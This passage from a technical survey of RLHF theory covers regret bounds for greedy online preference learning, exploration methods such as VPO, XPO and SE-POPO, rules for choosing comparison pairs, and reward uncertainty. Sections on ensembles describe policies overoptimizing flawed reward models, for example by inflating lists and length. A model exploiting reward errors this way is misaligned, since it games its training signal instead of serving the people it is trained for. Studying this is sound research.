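Wu and colleagues state their theorem with the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, but the proof in their appendix gives $(4/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$. At $\beta = 0.02$, even the smaller factor gives a regret bound of order $10^{21}$, which is too large to be useful. A greedy policy can lose at most 2 in any round, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bounded ratio keeps the penalty term below 1. Its regret over a million comparisons, roughly what Meta collected for Llama 2, therefore can't exceed two million.

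The exponent in this factor is the reward range divided by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a small factor. With a reward gap of 5.1, as in Li and colleagues' training run, the exponent at $\beta = 0.1$ is 51.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary or only a product of their proof. An earlier result suggests that some exponential factor is necessary. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study online DPO that samples both responses from the current policy and adds no exploration. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a problem with only two responses where, with constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

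The difficulty arises when the reference rarely produces the better response. Suppose the two responses have rewards 0 and 1, $\beta = 0.02$, and the reference gives the better one with probability $e^{-25}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The ideal policy gives it almost every time, because its reward multiplies its odds by $e^{50}$. After the penalty, this policy's value is about $1 - 0.02 \times 25 = 0.5$, compared with almost zero for the reference. But a learner that starts from the reference and samples two responses per round needs about 36 billion rounds, on average, before the better one first appears. Until then, every pair contains the same response twice.

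Sampling one response of each pair from the reference, as Wu and colleagues do, doesn't help here, because the reference rarely produces the better response. Unlike the standard loop, it does help when the reference gives a response fairly often but a mistaken reward model has made it rare in the current policy. If the reference gives that response 5% of the time, it still appears in about one pair in 20 at any $\beta$, so raters can correct the mistake.

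The example also assumes that the learner can't learn anything about the better response from comparisons between other responses. If it can, training can raise the better response's probability before the learner samples it.

### Getting rid of the exponential factor

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) obtain a bound for greedy learning without the exponential factor. They describe each response by $d$ numerical features and allow cyclic preferences. They first show that the loss is quadratic in the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upward at least as fast as a parabola), such as the KL divergence.

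They then assume that the learner has a separate exploration policy, which writes the second response in every pair. Its responses must vary in every feature direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is at least some positive number $C_{\min}$. This is essentially persistent excitation, introduced as an assumption. Up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

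$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4 (\log T)^2}{\beta\, C_{\min}},\;\; \frac{d^2\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\}.$$

In Wu and colleagues' proof, the KL penalty both limits the harm from small errors and supplies the exploration. Lee and colleagues' result shows that another policy can supply the exploration instead. Their theorem therefore supports combining greedy updates with deliberately varied data, which is a weaker claim than that the KL penalty is enough by itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several models or at different temperatures could provide the variety. Meta's engineers did both for Llama 2.

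The new bound is polynomial but still far too large for a language model. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, $C_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/d$, so $d^4/C_{\min}$ is at least $d^5$. For the 4,096 features in Li and colleagues' reward model, $d^5$ is about $10^{18}$.

### What else the proofs assume

The results of Wu and colleagues and of Kang require realizability, meaning that the true reward function must be in the class being fitted. If it isn't, the squared error approaches a positive value instead of zero. The learner can then lose a constant amount every round, which makes the regret grow in proportion to $T$.

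They also require exact optimization. The ratio is bounded for the policy in the formula, but not necessarily for the one PPO produces after a limited number of steps. Gradient updates change parameters that all responses share, so they can push a response's probability below the floor. Some common sampling settings also discard the least likely tokens (the word pieces a model builds text from), which gives some responses a probability of exactly zero.

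Finally, the reference has to stay fixed. Suppose developers instead use each round's policy as the reference for the next round. The rewards then accumulate in the exponent:

$$\pi_n(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_n(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference and $r_i$ is the reward model from round $i$. The bound on the ratio to $\pi_0$ becomes $e^{n/\beta}$, as if the penalty strength had fallen to $\beta/n$. Fifty rounds at $\beta = 1$ permit the same factor of $e^{50}$ as a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.02$.

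For example, let $\beta = 0.5$ and suppose the reward model keeps underrating a good response by 0.2 relative to an equally good alternative. With a fixed reference, the error multiplies the good response's odds by $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, no matter how many rounds pass. With a reference that moves every round, the factor after 15 rounds is $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. As the response becomes rarer, so do the comparisons that could correct its score. Sampling one response per pair from the original reference would protect against this, but sampling it from the newest reference would not, because that policy has also nearly stopped producing the good response.

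Updating the reference policy each round also changes the objective, so regret against a single best policy no longer measures performance on the objective being optimized.

### The case for greedy methods in practice

These bounds describe the worst case, and greedy sampling may do better in practice. A supervised fine-tuned model already gives good answers to many prompts, and a reward model generalizes from the responses it was trained on. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ allows for a reference that almost never produces the best response. If the reference gives a response 5% of the time, the optimized policy can make it at most 20 times as likely, however small $\beta$ is, because no probability can exceed 1.

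A very large probability ratio doesn't always mean the policy has moved to unfamiliar responses. The average ratio of more than $e^{25}$ that Dong and colleagues cite may be an example. If a response has 260 tokens and training makes each one 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about $e^{25}$ times as likely. A modest change in style can have that effect, and raters may already have compared many responses with similar qualities.

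*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), by Kim and colleagues, makes the case that the KL penalty is enough. Offline learning depends throughout on how well the reference policy's responses cover those of the best policy. In iterated learning, a first batch of comparisons improves the policy, which then generates a more informative second batch, and so on. Kim and colleagues argue that existing versions of on-policy DPO already benefit from this without an exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues, who favor deliberate exploration, also acknowledge experiments in which iterated DPO had significant benefits over offline DPO without such exploration.

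But Kim and colleagues' improvement requires a first batch that already contains some information about the best policy, and the size of that batch depends on how well the reference policy covers the best one. A few hundred pairs can be enough to start if good responses appear once in 500 samples. If they appear once in 70 billion, as in the two-response example, ordinary sampling won't find them, so the learner has to infer their value from other responses or search for them deliberately.

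## How should pairs of responses be chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward?

Searching deliberately requires a rule for choosing which responses raters compare. RLHF researchers took one such rule from adaptive control. Kumar and Becker (1982) proposed it in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* to overcome the kind of incomplete learning that Borkar and Varaiya had described in 1979.

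### Favoring models that promise more

A learner that has settled on a wrong model never overrates the best achievable reward, so Kumar and Becker add a bias toward optimism. Among models that fit the data about equally well, their controller prefers the one that promises the most. In a simplified form, the estimate at time $t$ is

$$\hat m_t = \arg\max_m \big\{ \log L_t(m) + \alpha_t\, J^\star(m) \big\},$$

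where $L_t(m)$ is the likelihood of the data under model $m$, $J^\star(m)$ is the best average reward that any policy could earn if $m$ were true, and $\alpha_t$ sets the strength of the bias. The controller then acts as if $\hat m_t$ were correct.

Return to the shop whose true demand is $10 - p$, and suppose the seller considers three demand lines:

| Candidate | Predicted sales at 4 | Best price | Promised revenue | Predicted sales at 8 |
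|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 1.5p | 6 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 − p (the truth) | 6 | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| 8 − 0.5p | 6 | 8 | 32 | 4 |

All three lines predict the same sales at 4, the price where the certainty-equivalent seller got stuck. The reward-biased seller adopts the third line because it predicts a reward of 32, and so charges 8, a price at which the three lines predict different sales. Sales average 2, the likelihood of both wrong lines drops sharply within a few days, and the seller lowers the price to 5.

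The bias has to grow without limit, so that chance fluctuations in the likelihood can't favor a low-value model forever. It also has to grow more slowly than $t$. A model that mispredicts current observations loses log-likelihood in proportion to $t$, and this loss eventually outweighs any slower-growing bias. Kumar and Becker proved that their controller's long-run average cost equals that of a controller that knew the transition probabilities from the start. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that the method's regret grows only like $\log T$.

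### Three versions for language models

In May 2024, three teams independently applied this idea to RLHF. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, give the most direct version, VPO. It fits the reward by solving

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r \big\{ \ell(r; D_t) + \alpha\, J^\star(r) \big\}, \qquad J^\star(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual log-likelihood of the raters' choices and $J(r,\pi)$ is the KL-penalized objective under reward $r$. The next policy is the optimum for $r_{t+1}$, and it writes both responses in the next pair.

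Comparisons leave the absolute level of the reward undetermined, so the bonus would favor infinitely high rewards. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under some fixed *calibration policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The bonus then measures how much better the best policy is than the calibration policy.

This requirement also removes the need for a separate reward model. The exact solution for the optimal policy implies that $\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ for every response $y$. Averaging over the calibration policy makes the reward term vanish, which leaves

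$$J^\star(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The bonus in effect lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses. The method never calculates how uncertain any reward is. This is its main advantage for language models, because confidence intervals for large neural networks are extremely difficult to construct, according to Mei and colleagues.

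The version by Xie and colleagues, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. It trains the policy to maximize

$$\sum_{D_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i).$$

The first sum is the ordinary DPO objective. In the second, $\tilde y_i$ is a response sampled from the reference policy in round $i$. XPO also changes the pairs by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference, because Xie and colleagues found that drawing both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference covers the good responses well.

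XPO solves the two-response problem on which greedy learning failed. In that problem, $\beta$ was 0.02 and the reference almost never gave the better response. The first pair therefore almost certainly contains the common response twice, and the second sum favors the policy that makes that response least likely. If rewards can differ by at most 1, this policy multiplies the rare response's odds by $e^{50}$ and produces it almost every time. The second comparison is then between the two different responses.

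In a problem with more responses, the learner may have to try many untested ones before it finds a good one. XPO's guarantee measures this difficulty with *coverability*, the smallest factor $C$ for which a single sampling distribution can give every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. With two responses the factor is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. For realistic text it could be very large. The number of comparisons in the guarantee also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, though no longer with $1/\beta$. The new objective isn't convex, so Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimize as $\beta$ shrinks.

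*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SELM. When two reward models fit the data equally well, SELM favors the one that assigns a higher maximum reward to responses raters haven't judged, so that the next policy generates those responses. The resulting bonus is nearly the same as XPO's. In practice, SELM runs for three rounds. In each, the latest model writes one new response per prompt, an automatic ranker compares it with two responses already in the dataset, and training uses the best and worst of the three. The newly trained model then becomes the reference, a step the theory doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed reference.

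Lowering the probability of some responses raises the probability of others, but the bonus doesn't specify which. That depends on the DPO term and how the model generalizes, and the responses that become more likely aren't always better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found that XPO's responses were slightly longer than ordinary DPO's. They attribute this to the bonus, which gives the model an incentive to write longer text.

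### Why two optimistic responses can be the wrong pair

Li and Yan identified a flaw in how VPO collects data. Its bonus favors responses whose reward is uncertain relative to the calibration policy, but VPO collects comparisons between two responses from the current policy. Each comparison reduces uncertainty about the difference between their rewards, which may not be the uncertainty that matters.

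The paper's first example has one prompt and three responses. The true reward is 1 for $a_0$ and 0 for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The reference policy produces each response with probability 1/3, and the calibration policy produces $a_0$ with probability greater than 1/2. The fitted rewards must lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, with $r_{\max}/\beta$ at least 3.

1. The first policy is uniform, so the first pair misses $a_0$ with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$.
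2. If it does, the data concern only the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Nothing limits the gap between either of them and $a_0$.
3. The bonus is largest when the best policy looks far better than the calibration policy, which mostly gives $a_0$. VPO therefore sets the reward of $a_0$ to 0 and that of $a_1$ or $a_2$ to $r_{\max}$.
4. The next policy gives $a_0$ with probability at most $1/(2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$. The next pair almost certainly compares $a_1$ and $a_2$ again, and the learner is back at step 2.

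Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%, every policy from the second round through round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ falls at least 1/2 short of the best achievable value. With $r_{\max} = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and $2.6\times10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. The learner's fitted reward for $a_0$ is wrong throughout these rounds, and more comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ can't correct it.

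Weakening the bonus doesn't help. When the data contain no information about the reward of $a_0$, the likelihood is the same for every value of that reward, so the bonus determines the estimate even when $\alpha$ is tiny.

The result depends on the calibration policy. If that policy were uniform, like the reference, then once enough comparisons had shown $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be equal, $J^\star$ would be larger with $a_0$ at $r_{\max}$ than at 0, and the same bonus would send the learner to $a_0$. The example is therefore not an objection to every version of VPO, but it shows that calibrating against a set of good answers, which might seem the natural choice, can steer the policy away from those answers.

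### How an exponential delay fits inside a good regret rate

Mei and colleagues proved that VPO's regret grows only like $\sqrt T$ when the reward is linear in known features. Wu and colleagues' bound for greedy learning grows even more slowly, logarithmically in $T$. Neither result rules out a delay of $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, because these growth rates describe how regret increases with $T$ when $r_{\max}$ and $\beta$ are fixed, and the delay depends on $r_{\max}$ and $\beta$.

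A learner that loses 1/2 in each of the first $N$ rounds and performs perfectly from then on has total regret of at most $N/2$, which doesn't grow with $T$ after round $N$. Judged by growth rate, this is better than any $\log T$ guarantee. But if $N$ is $10^{21}$, the learner won't improve within any practical number of rounds.

The published constants are large enough to allow such a delay. VPO's bound contains the factor $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward's weights. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, that factor is about $4\times10^{22}$. A logarithmic bound with the constant $e^{1/\beta}$ also allows a long delay. At $\beta = 0.1$, it permits a regret of about 205,000 by round 11,000, while a learner that loses 1/2 in every round has a regret of only 5,500 by then. A team that plans to buy 10,000 comparisons would spend its entire budget during such a delay.

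### Why a fixed opponent can fail too

The obvious fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that raters make the comparison the bonus is about. XPO does this, using the reference policy as the calibration policy. Li and Yan's second example shows what happens when the reference policy is poor.

Suppose again that there are three responses. This time $a_0$ is bad, with reward 0, while $a_1$ has reward $r_{\max}$ and $a_2$ has reward $r_{\max} - 2$. The reference policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/\kappa$ each, and $a_0$ otherwise. If $r_{\max} = 10$ and $\kappa = 10{,}000$, nearly every pair consists of $a_0$ and either $a_1$ or $a_2$, and $a_0$ almost always loses.

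Raters choose $a_1$ over $a_0$ 99.995% of the time and $a_2$ over $a_0$ 99.97% of the time. Both rates are saturated near 100%, so these comparisons reveal little about which of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is better. A direct comparison is much more informative, because raters prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ 88% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry information formula, estimating the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$ through $a_0$ takes about 2,600 comparisons of each response with $a_0$ to match the precision of one direct comparison.

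Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64, a learner using the reference as its opponent stays at least 0.01 below the best value for $\min\{\kappa,\ \tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}\}$ rounds, which is 10,000 here. The loss can be much larger than 0.01. If $a_0$ has lost every comparison, the optimistic estimate gives both $a_1$ and $a_2$ the maximum reward, so the policy chooses the worse of them half the time and loses about 1 unit per round when $\beta$ is small.

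Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) had avoided this problem by assumption in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, which also compares exploratory behavior with a fixed baseline. Their proof assumes that the feature differences between the two vary at least in proportion to the baseline's own features. This keeps the differences from vanishing, but in Li and Yan's example the raters' answers reveal little even when the feature differences are arbitrarily large.

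### Opponents that improve with the policy

Li and Yan address this by replacing the calibration policy in every round. Their algorithm fits the reward with a bonus for doing better than the current policy $\pi_t$, and the policy that is optimal under that reward becomes $\pi_{t+1}$. Raters then compare a response from $\pi_t$ with one from $\pi_{t+1}$. Because $\pi_{t+1}$ favors responses whose advantage over $\pi_t$ is uncertain, these comparisons test that advantage.

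In the first example, a policy that concentrates on $a_1$ and $a_2$ becomes the baseline. The response whose advantage over this baseline is most uncertain is now $a_0$, so the next policy produces $a_0$ and raters compare it with $a_1$ or $a_2$. In the second example, $a_0$ stops being the opponent as soon as the policy stops producing it, and raters begin to compare $a_1$ with $a_2$.

For a single prompt with $A$ possible responses, the regret is of order

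$$T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}},$$

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in $A$, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$. It also contains $\kappa^\beta$, where $\kappa$ now measures how much the reference favors bad responses over good ones. Even at $\kappa = 10^{10}$, this factor is only 1.6 when $\beta = 0.02$. The exponent is close to 1/2 when the penalty is weak, which is the usual rate for bandits, and rises to 2/3 at $\beta = 1$.

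At $\beta = 1$ this is much worse than Wu and colleagues' greedy bound, whose exponential factor is harmless under such a strong penalty. The new scheme is therefore useful mainly under weak penalties. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential constants must have a slower rate in $T$, but they leave open whether their rate is the best possible. Even polynomial dependence on $A$ can make the bound very large, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and the theorem has no mechanism for generalizing from one to another.

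Chen and colleagues handle large reward ranges with a similar method, SE-POPO. They show that exponential dependence on the reward range comes from comparing responses whose rewards differ greatly, where a tiny error in the predicted win rate corresponds to a large error in reward. Xie and colleagues had described this dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

SE-POPO changes the bonus to favor reward models under which the policy has a high probability of beating the opponent, instead of models that give the policy a high reward. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bonus stays bounded however large a reward the model predicts. SE-POPO also keeps the same opponent for a whole stage of training, then replaces it with the policy produced by that stage.

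Suppose the best response has a reward 10 units higher than the reference. Every decent response beats the reference almost every time, so the first stage can't identify the best one. But it can find a policy that wins nearly as often as the best response would, and even a 73% win rate implies a lead of one unit. That policy becomes the next opponent. After about ten stages, the opponent is close enough to the best response for raters' choices to distinguish the remaining candidates.

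SE-POPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after a number of comparisons proportional to $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. At $R_{\max} = 10$, $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million, while the corresponding factor for XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, is about $2\times10^{17}$. SE-POPO's main proof assumes that the win probability is linear in the features of a pair. It also lets $\beta$ shrink toward zero as data accumulate, so it doesn't refute Li and Yan's conjecture, which allows the $\sqrt T$ rate in that limit.

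Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using another reward model in place of the raters. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterated DPO. These differences are small, and three rounds are too few to test the theory's predictions about many stages.

Their test that varied only the opponent is more informative. They ran iterated DPO twice, once with both responses from the latest policy and once with one response from the initial model. After two rounds, each version beat the initial model about 87% of the time. After three, the version with two current responses won 91.2% of the time and the other 89.4%. This result agrees with the second example. It seems to conflict with the first, but that example describes a response the policy has stopped producing, and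 an experiment that measures average performance over three rounds is unlikely to detect such a response.

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, likewise uses the previous policy as the opponent, but trains a separate "enhancer" policy to challenge it. The enhancer maximizes

$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big]\Big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

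where $y_1$ comes from the enhancer, $y_2$ from the previous policy, $\lambda$ is a small regularizing constant, and the $z_i$ are the feature differences in earlier pairs. In the terms of persistent excitation, it looks for directions that past comparisons have neglected. The matrix $\Sigma$ omits the factor $\sigma'$, so a comparison with a foregone conclusion counts as much as a close one. The cost of this appears in the regret bound, $\kappa d\sqrt K$ for $K$ rounds, where $\kappa$ is Li and colleagues' measure of saturation, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$.

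### Choosing the pair on which reward models disagree

A more direct approach is to estimate the uncertainty. A *deep ensemble* does this with several reward models trained on the same data from different initial weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where comparisons are scarce. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), the ensemble consists of small networks on top of one frozen language model, and a penalty ties each network to its own initial weights so that they don't all converge to the same function. Because the networks share the same frozen features, their disagreement can't reveal a quality that those features miss.

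Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared several ways of using this kind of uncertainty. For each prompt, a language model wrote 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two of them for a simulated rater. One rule, *infomax*, picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the sampled reward models. Another, *double Thompson sampling*, draws a reward model at random and takes its favorite response, then draws again until it obtains a different favorite. (If repeated draws fail, it picks the second response at random.)

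The difference between the rules is visible with four responses and four equally credible reward models:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The models' predictions differ most for C against D. Two models predict that C wins 88% of the time, and two predict that it wins 12% of the time. For A against B, the predictions are closer together, at 62% and 38%. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, although every model ranks both far below A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because two models rank A highest and two rank B highest.

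Dwaracherla and colleagues point out this weakness of infomax. In their experiments, double Thompson sampling did better than both infomax and the best rule they could find that used a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. The language model that wrote the candidates did not learn during these experiments, so they test how to choose among available responses but not how to produce new ones.

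*AERO* (2026) combines the two rules. It picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then picks as the challenger the candidate whose predicted result against that response varies most across the ensemble. In the table, if the first response is A, the challenger is B. *AERO* also discards pairs that look intrinsically ambiguous, to avoid collecting labels that are close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this loses useful information, because an even split of preferences between two very different responses is evidence that their rewards are equal.

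*Information-directed sampling* measures the information expected from a rater's choice, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. This is 0.47 bits for C against D and 0.04 bits for A against B. The method in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* maximizes the sum of the expected reward and an information term, and has regret of order $\sqrt T$ on average over the prior. If the reward of a pair is the average of its two responses' rewards, such a sum selects A and B unless one bit counts for more than about nine units of reward. Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble and information-directed selection online, while the policy is also learning, and report needing far fewer labels.

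### How far these rules are from dual control

Dual control would value a comparison by its effect on later decisions. Suppose the learner in the table will answer the same prompt 1,000 more times, with no KL penalty, and can request one comparison first. Comparing C with D has no value, because neither outcome would lead the learner to use C or D. Comparing A with B can change the learner's choice. If B wins, the expected reward of B rises from 3 to 3.12 and the learner switches to B. If A wins, the learner uses A and gets 3. The average is 3.06, a gain of 0.06 per answer, or about 61 units in total. The same comparison would have no value if the learner had no more answers to give.

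None of the rules makes this calculation. Optimistic methods such as VPO and XPO act on a favorable guess without predicting what a comparison will reveal. If the guess is wrong, the comparison can correct it only if the result can contradict it. Li and Yan's algorithm and SE-POPO make this more likely by choosing a better opponent, but they don't predict how the answer will change the estimate either. Jia's enhancer measures where data are scarce, whether or not the answer could affect the best policy.

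Infomax predicts how uncertain the next answer is, but not how useful that answer would be. Double Thompson sampling compares responses that might be best, but its choice of pair doesn't depend on how many prompts remain. Information-directed sampling comes closest to measuring this usefulness because it weighs information against reward, but it assigns information a value instead of deriving one from the remaining decisions. The optimistic methods account for the horizon only through the strength of the bonus. For example, VPO's theorem sets $\alpha$ roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

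Planning matters even within a single round, because developers collect labels in batches. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 32 pairs at a time and Asghari and colleagues 64, and production teams often collect a week's worth. If the ensemble's members disagree about whether raters like flattery, a rule that scores each pair separately may fill a large batch with pairs that test flattery, although the first few hundred answers would have settled the question. A dual controller would choose each pair by taking into account the information expected from the others. Doing that exactly would require predicting the reward model that would result from each possible set of answers, and a batch of 64 comparisons has $2^{64}$ possible sets.

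## Should training seek or avoid responses whose reward is uncertain?

Exploration methods favor responses whose reward is uncertain, a form of what control theory calls probing. Chen and colleagues describe optimistic bonuses as deliberately overestimating such rewards so that the policy tries those responses. Many other RLHF methods underestimate uncertain rewards instead, which is a form of caution in control theory. Their designers worry that a high score may be a mistake, and that training will lead the policy to the responses whose scores are most mistaken.

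Methods that avoid uncertain responses and methods that seek them sometimes measure nearly the same thing. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty on feature directions that the supervised fine-tuning data cover poorly. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a bonus for directions that past comparisons cover poorly.

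### One formula with two signs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both adjustments from one formula. They replace the single reward of a response with a probability distribution, and then ask which score the policy should maximize. The answer is

$$\tilde r_{\pm} = \pm\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big],$$

which for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ equals $\mu \pm \sigma^2/2\beta$.

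The optimistic version averages $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor by which RLHF reweights a response, over the possible rewards. High rewards count for more than low ones because the exponential curves upward. In the pessimistic version, an adversary can make the reward distribution worse but incurs a KL penalty for departing from what the learner believes. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the reward adjustment is 0.45, which multiplies the odds of the response by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, in the optimistic version and divides them by the same factor in the pessimistic version.

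Maximizing expected reward justifies neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so a learner with correct beliefs and no later decisions should use the mean reward. (In the tank example, minimizing expected squared error did lead to caution, because an input with an uncertain effect increases that error.) A bonus makes sense if the learner can later use what it learns from uncertain responses, and dual control would derive the bonus's size from those later decisions instead of from $\beta$. A penalty makes sense if the beliefs are unreliable or bad answers matter more than good ones. The beliefs usually are unreliable, because a fitted reward model has errors and training searches a huge number of responses for the highest scores.

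The pessimistic version also connects three older rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested on ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The rules use the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the pessimistic version approaches the average as $\beta$ becomes very large and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. They also show that it equals the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ when the scores are normally distributed.

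For example, if eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1, the average is 1.4.

| β | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.84 | −6.6 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the normal approximation is far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as a default, because the usual three to ten models are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

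The formula doesn't determine how cautious to be, either. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's cost equal to the policy's $\beta$ for simplicity, though they acknowledge the two can differ. At $\beta = 0.01$, this gives $\lambda = 50$. Coste and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = 0.5$ when they used the reward models to pick the best of $n$ sampled responses.

Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure the true reward, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, they found no overoptimization with the lowest-score rule or the variance rule, but they did find it with averaging when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model,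 stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

### What the uncertainty estimates miss

An ensemble measures uncertainty by disagreement, so it misses any error that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

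Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one pretraining run. In a summarization test with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by the average score of an ensemble from different runs beat the supervised model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a run and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After RLHF against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

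Adding ensemble members won't solve this problem. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, training on its average score approaches the result of training on the average reward function that the fitting procedure produces. The difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ members, but any bias in that average function remains.

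Neither avoiding nor seeking uncertain responses corrects an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every model overrates lists by about 1, and their scores for lists have a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is only 0.05, so the policy still gains reward by writing lists. A rule that sends raters the responses on which the models disagree would also select few lists.

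Instead of an ensemble, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one reward model (PURM) to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. To predict a rater's choice, they average the Bradley–Terry probability over both responses' reward distributions. Their measure of uncertainty, $u$, is the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses. For two normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, whose means differ by $d$, the overlap is

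$$\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/s}\;\, e^{-d^2/(4s)}, \qquad s = \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2.$$

The policy then maximizes $r - \lambda u$, where $r$ is the mean. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
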